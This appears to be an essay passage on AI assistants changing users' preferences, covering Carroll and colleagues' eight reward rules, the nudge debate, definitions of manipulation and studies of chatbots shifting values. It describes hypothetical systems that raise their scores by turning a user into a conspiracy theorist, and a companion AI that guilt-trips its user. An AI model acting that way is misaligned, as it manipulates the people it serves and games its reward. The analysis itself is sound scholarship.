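It would help to know why she changed her mind. She may just be hungry. *Constructive Alignment* cites research showing that people often plan to wait for the better of two rewards while both are distant, then take the sooner one when it comes within reach. If hunger is the reason, the earlier request is probably the better guide. She may have learned something, such as the result of a blood test, which favours the later request. Or she may have come to care more about eating with her friends than about her cholesterol, and then neither request is better informed. She might order the food in the same words in all three cases.

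### Eight rules for whose judgement counts

A developer who trains an assistant has to decide which changes are acceptable, because training needs scores and every score reflects some version of the user's preferences. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules, including real-time reward, the rule that turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

| Rule | How it judges what the system does | How it fails |
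|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By the person as she is at each step | Rewards the system for making her someone who gives higher scores |
| Final reward | By the person as she is at the end | Ignores all her earlier objections |
| Initial reward | By the person as she was at the start | Holds her to old wants, or makes her miserable in pursuit of them |
| Natural-shift reward | By the person she would have been at each step without the system | Gives up on improvements she wouldn't have reached alone, and can still cause harmful influence |
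| Constrained real-time reward | By real-time reward, but only among policies that leave her preferences to develop as they would have anyway | Rules out good influence along with bad, often leaving only inaction |
| Myopic reward | By the person as she is now, looking one step ahead | Permits clickbait and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | By one version of her that the designer considers correct | Requires someone to choose that version, and can still push her away from it |
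| ParetoUD | By every version of her that could come about, each of which must like the policy at least as much as inaction | Often permits only inaction |

Final reward is even more dangerous for Bob than real-time reward. Under real-time reward, converting him scores higher than inaction only over three or more steps. Under final reward, a single step is enough, because the converted Bob rates that step at 100, while an unconverted Bob would have rated inaction at 10. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles final reward, since people rate an answer after it has affected them.

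Initial reward scores the system by the preferences a user had when the developer recorded them, so the system gains nothing by changing those preferences. In the original example, the system leaves Bob alone. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer records his preferences, the highest-scoring policy is to keep him one, and to convert him back if he drifts away. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Recording his preferences again every few months may not help, because if the system has kept him the same, he will give the same answers.

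They also illustrate lock-in with an imagined cooking game. A player starts out caring only about delivering plates of soup, but she enjoys any task more after doing it. A robot that serves her initial preferences has a reason to stop her from adding an onion to a pot, even when adding it would raise the score, because she might start to enjoy adding onions. An assistant that served only Alice's first request might likewise have a reason to keep her anxious about her health, because she might change her mind if she relaxed.

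Under initial reward, an assistant can also push a person away from the preferences it is meant to serve. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek has one great ambition, to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He does nothing about it, but his assistant could motivate him. If he becomes a poet, he will hate it. The ambitious Derek wants to be pushed, so under initial reward the assistant pushes him, and continues even when Derek the poet rates each step at −10. Carroll and colleagues consider this undesirable, though they say readers may disagree with such verdicts. Someone who thinks achievement matters more than happiness might side with the ambitious Derek.

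An agent that maximizes real-time reward leaves Derek alone but converts Bob, whereas one that maximizes initial reward keeps Bob as he was but makes Derek a miserable poet.

Another example suggests that no general rule of this kind will work. Diana is scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She is tired and doesn't want the nudge. Once she has exercised, she is glad of it and wants the trainer to nudge her in future, even when she is tired. Carroll and colleagues give Diana the same numbers as Bob, so any rule that uses only these numbers must treat them alike. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the recommender to leave Bob alone. To get both results, a developer needs information that the model leaves out, such as what the system is offering and how it causes the change.

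### Acting only when every version agrees

ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own attempt to avoid choosing between versions of a person. Its main requirement is *unambiguous desirability*. Take every state of mind θ that the person could reach under some policy, and let EU_θ(π) be the total score that this version of her would expect to give policy π over the whole period. A policy is unambiguously desirable if

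EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every reachable θ.

Among the policies that pass, ParetoUD picks one where no other passing policy is better for one version of the person and at least as good for all the others. This avoids a weakness of real-time reward, which requires comparing one version's points with another's.

ParetoUD works well for Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The assistant could persuade Taylor to do either. Taylor would prefer whichever career they ended up in, but every version of Taylor ranks staying undecided last, so the rule allows persuasion toward either career. However, it doesn't determine which one the assistant should promote. An assistant that always promoted teaching, perhaps because a college paid its developer, would still satisfy ParetoUD.

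Usually the versions disagree and the rule permits nothing. The original Bob vetoes the conspiracy content, and the tired Diana vetoes the nudge. Versions who may never exist also have a veto. If Bob could become a conspiracy theorist who would object to lessons in checking sources, an assistant may not give him those lessons. *Constructive Alignment* therefore predicts that the rule will recommend inaction in many real situations. Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule is conservative, and suggest that if no action passes, developers should ask whether to build the system at all.

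It is hard to say what inaction would mean for Alice. If it means that the assistant orders nothing, then inaction is exactly what her earlier self requested, so the rule favors her earlier preferences. If it means that Alice has no assistant, a delivery app shapes her tastes instead by sending her discounts at dinner time. Against that baseline, an assistant that left her tastes unchanged would count as influencing her, because the app would have changed them.

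Researchers who study whether social media platforms amplify certain content have the same difficulty choosing a baseline. Carroll and colleagues list comparisons with a chronological feed, other recommenders, random recommendations and no platform at all, each of which addresses a different question.

In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), participants talked to an AI system every day for a month about personal matters, non-personal matters or anything they liked. In the personal group, the share who preferred AI for discussing personal issues rose from 31.6% to 43.2%, while the share who preferred a human fell from 82.6% to 72.3%. In the non-personal group, the preference for AI hardly changed, going from 20.2% to 19.0%. After adjusting for participants' initial preferences, the odds of preferring AI at the end were about three times as high in the personal group.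 This comparison is good evidence that the topic of the conversations changed what people wanted, but it doesn't establish whether they had found a useful source of support or were drifting away from their friends.

### Past, present and future selves

Philosophers debated changing preferences long before AI assistants existed. Parfit considered the ideal of judging a life as a whole, from no particular moment, but thought it impossible in practice because people make every judgement at some moment. He also described a "present-aim theory", under which a person's current aims should guide her and her future aims carry no special weight. Carroll and colleagues consider this broadly the same as initial reward, so the objection from Derek's case also applies to it.

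Richard Pettigrew proposes a compromise that takes a weighted average of what a person's past, present and future selves value. Suppose the earlier Alice rates a delivered burger at −10 and a refusal at 6, while the later Alice rates them at 8 and −4. If the earlier Alice has weight *w* and the later Alice has weight 1 − *w*, delivering the burger is worth 8 − 18*w* and refusing is worth 10*w* − 4, so the assistant should deliver it only if *w* is below about 0.43.

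The difficulty is choosing *w*. If Alice sets it at 0.7 for her first request in the morning and 0.3 for her second in the evening, the plan that was right in the morning is wrong by evening. Carroll and colleagues consider Pettigrew's approach a significant step forward, but they point out that resetting the weights at each decision can produce inconsistent plans in this way. They also doubt that a person's weights are separate from her values. For example, the original Bob's horror of conspiracy theories already includes a view about how much a happy conspiracy theorist's opinion should count. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object more broadly that dividing a person into moments ignores the practical unity that makes her one person.

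Derek doesn't know what being a poet will be like, and no weighting can solve that problem. L. A. Paul argues that people have no rational basis for choosing some experiences beforehand, because those experiences change their values so deeply. Having a first child may be one. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) applies her argument to assistants, which mostly can't predict what such an experience would be like for their users either. An assistant that anchors people to their present values may keep them from experiences that would help them grow. The paper proposes that the assistant quickly update its model of the user's values. This makes users less locked in to their old values, but it also means the assistant follows their later values more closely, including values it helped to create.

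### Better off, as judged by whom?

The economist Richard Thaler and the lawyer Cass Sunstein made a similar proposal about policy in their book *Nudge* (2008). A nudge, such as placing fruit at eye level in a canteen, should make people "better off, as judged by themselves." The economist Sugden objects in *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles* that Thaler and Sunstein switch between two readings of this phrase. The first covers a wide range of nudges but no longer rules out paternalism. The second gives more meaning to the claim that people want to make the healthy choice, but it covers far fewer cases than Thaler and Sunstein intend. Alice's first request fits the second reading because she asked for help before anyone offered it. A tired Diana who has never asked for a nudge is a less clear case.

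Sunstein (2017), in *‘Better Off, as Judged by Themselves’*, replies by separating nudges into two groups. Some serve a clear prior preference or help with self-control. With others, people would be content with more than one outcome, or the nudge itself shapes what they prefer. Collins (2018), in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, quotes Sunstein's example of a nudge that shapes preferences. Mary starts out by default in a cheap health plan with limited cover, prefers it and has no interest in switching. If she had started out in a different plan, she would have preferred that one.

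According to *Sugden v. Sunstein on Nudging, Round 3* (2019), Sugden argues that preferences that depend on the context can't be the basis for choosing that context. This applies to the traveller whose assistant tossed a coin and began suggesting evening flights. Her sincere approval after a year can't justify the assistant's choice, because she might have approved of morning flights just as sincerely.

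Asking people both before and after a change is a stricter test. Paul and Sunstein have suggested that a nudge is legitimate if the person judges afterwards that it made her better off. Pettigrew replies that an illegitimate nudge could itself produce that judgement, so he would also require her to approve beforehand. His test would protect Bob, but it would also forbid changes that people welcome only once they have happened. Carroll and colleagues describe unambiguous desirability as a generalisation of Pettigrew's test, so it has the same drawback.

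Approval both before and after a change can also mislead if the person has never had much to choose from. Jon Elster called preferences that adjust to limited options adaptive, like those of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. A traveller who has been short of money all her life may say that comfort doesn't matter to her, both before and after an assistant books her a year of the cheapest seats. Her answers agree because both reflect the same lack of money. The assistant shouldn't conclude that she is wrong about herself, but it could show her a better seat when one costs only a little more.

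### Judging the influence by how it works

Approval is unreliable and the same numbers can describe Bob and Diana, so another approach is to look at how an influence works. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2018) defines manipulation as influence that covertly subverts another person's power to decide. Its companion paper, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, adds that online manipulation exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions. One example is Facebook, which reportedly let advertisers reach teenagers when they felt "worthless" and "insecure". By this definition, an assistant would also be manipulating Alice if it offered her a burger at the hour when she usually gives in and didn't tell her why it chose that hour.

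Hiddenness is a useful warning sign, but it doesn't settle every case. Suppose Alice asks her assistant to leave fast food out of her search results and not to mention it each time. Whenever the assistant does this, it hides its influence and makes use of a weakness it knows she has, but this is what she wanted. Manipulation can also happen almost entirely in the open, as when an AI companion tells its user how hurt it will be if she goes out tonight. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, argues that manipulation is only sometimes hidden but always careless, meaning that the manipulator doesn't care whether the influence gives the person good reasons.

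*Autonomy and online manipulation* argues that a person can remain fully autonomous even while someone manipulates her, and that anyone who claims a technology reduces people's autonomy therefore has to test that claim empirically.

A second test is whether the influence bypasses the person's reasoning. This rules out a flashing countdown but allows a fair comparison of two coats. Acquired tastes are harder to judge. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention people who practise an art form in order to appreciate it better. If Alice's assistant orders well-cooked vegetables for two months and she comes to like them, no argument has persuaded her, but few people would call this manipulation. The test can also be too lenient. The agent that swayed the 50 analysts gave them honest arguments, but a coin flip had decided which side it argued for.

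It is sometimes unclear whether an influence has bypassed a person's reasoning. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), people talked for up to ten minutes with an AI "thinking partner" that named no values and argued for no side. They then gave more priority to personal concerns than people in an AI control condition without interaction, by 0.31 to 0.43 points on the rating scale. The shift had receded by the next task. Such a small, brief shift matters only if the user makes an important decision while it lasts, such as whether to take a job abroad.

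The third test is whether the influence would survive disclosure, which could mean that it would still work if the user knew about it. An influence that fails this test is suspect, but the test is too permissive. Warnings didn't stop the biased writing assistant from shifting people's views, and an influence that survives a warning may just be a strong one. Strong influences can also last. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), short conversations moved people's moral judgements in the direction the researchers had chosen, and the shift lasted for 14 days.

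Disclosure could instead mean that the user would accept the influence if someone explained it to her. This reading is close to the warning sign in Anthropic's constitution for Claude, and it explains why Alice's edited search results are fine. But the user's answer depends on whether she hears the explanation before or after the influence changes her. After his conversion, Bob would probably be grateful to hear how the recommender changed him, so the explanation has to come first. Even then, Derek could hear a complete explanation and still not know what he was agreeing to.

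Sharma and colleagues turned these ideas into instructions for a model that classified real conversations. Their rubric distinguishes a user who has refined her values from one who has taken on moral positions that feel foreign to her because of the AI. Signs of distortion include feeling "talked into" a view, or resenting having left a moral judgement to the AI. The model must also answer "no" or "unknown" unless the user connects her regret to something the AI said or did. This prevents false alarms, since people change their minds for many reasons. It also means the rubric detects influence only when the user comes to resent it, so it would miss Bob if he were content.

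Some evidence suggests that people want limits on AI's influence. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents rejected AI that influences users' opinions, a category that included biased AI. The next most common objection, to AI that imitates human behaviour, came from 5%. The figures don't show whether people object to all influence or only to hidden influence.

### Where the four views part over Alice

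On the value-learning view, both of Alice's requests are evidence of what she wants. Suppose that ordering the food is worth 5 if she has really changed her mind and −10 if she will regret it, and that refusing is worth 0. The assistant should order only if it is more than two thirds sure that she has changed her mind. If it is still only 60% sure after asking her, it should refuse, even though she insists. The calculation assumes that both requests come from the same set of wants, so it gives no guidance if her wants have changed.

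Under the proxy-metric view, what happened between the requests matters. If the developer trained the assistant on her ratings, and the assistant earned higher ratings by soothing her worries, then the assistant helped cause the second request, and that request deserves less weight. If the assistant did not do this, the view offers little guidance about the food.

On the construction view, neither request is final. The assistant would remind her why she made the first one, ask what has changed, and let her decide. The wording of the reminder could steer her, as examples and explanations can.

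On the loyalty view, Alice gives the instructions and may withdraw them. A good assistant would keep to the spirit of its promise by not giving in at her first request, but it would probably order the food if she still wanted it after a reminder. A restaurant's commission would not affect how hard it tried to dissuade her. The economist Sugden might reach the same result for a different reason. IREF's *Sugden's response to behavioural paternalism* explains that he thinks of a responsible person as someone who treats her past, present and future actions as her own, and that he values her opportunity to choose whether or not her choices are consistent.

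The views therefore differ most when Alice insists and the assistant still doubts her. But none of them allows the assistant to influence her into making the second request, and all of them give it a reason to record the first one and why she made it. They could also agree that the assistant should ask her, when she first requests its help, what to do if she changes her mind. She might choose a firm refusal for a month, a day's delay, or a single reminder. From her answer, the assistant would learn how much authority she wants her later self to have, which it can't learn from either request. Alice can leave such instructions because she can foresee her craving, but Derek can't, because he has no idea that he will hate being a poet.
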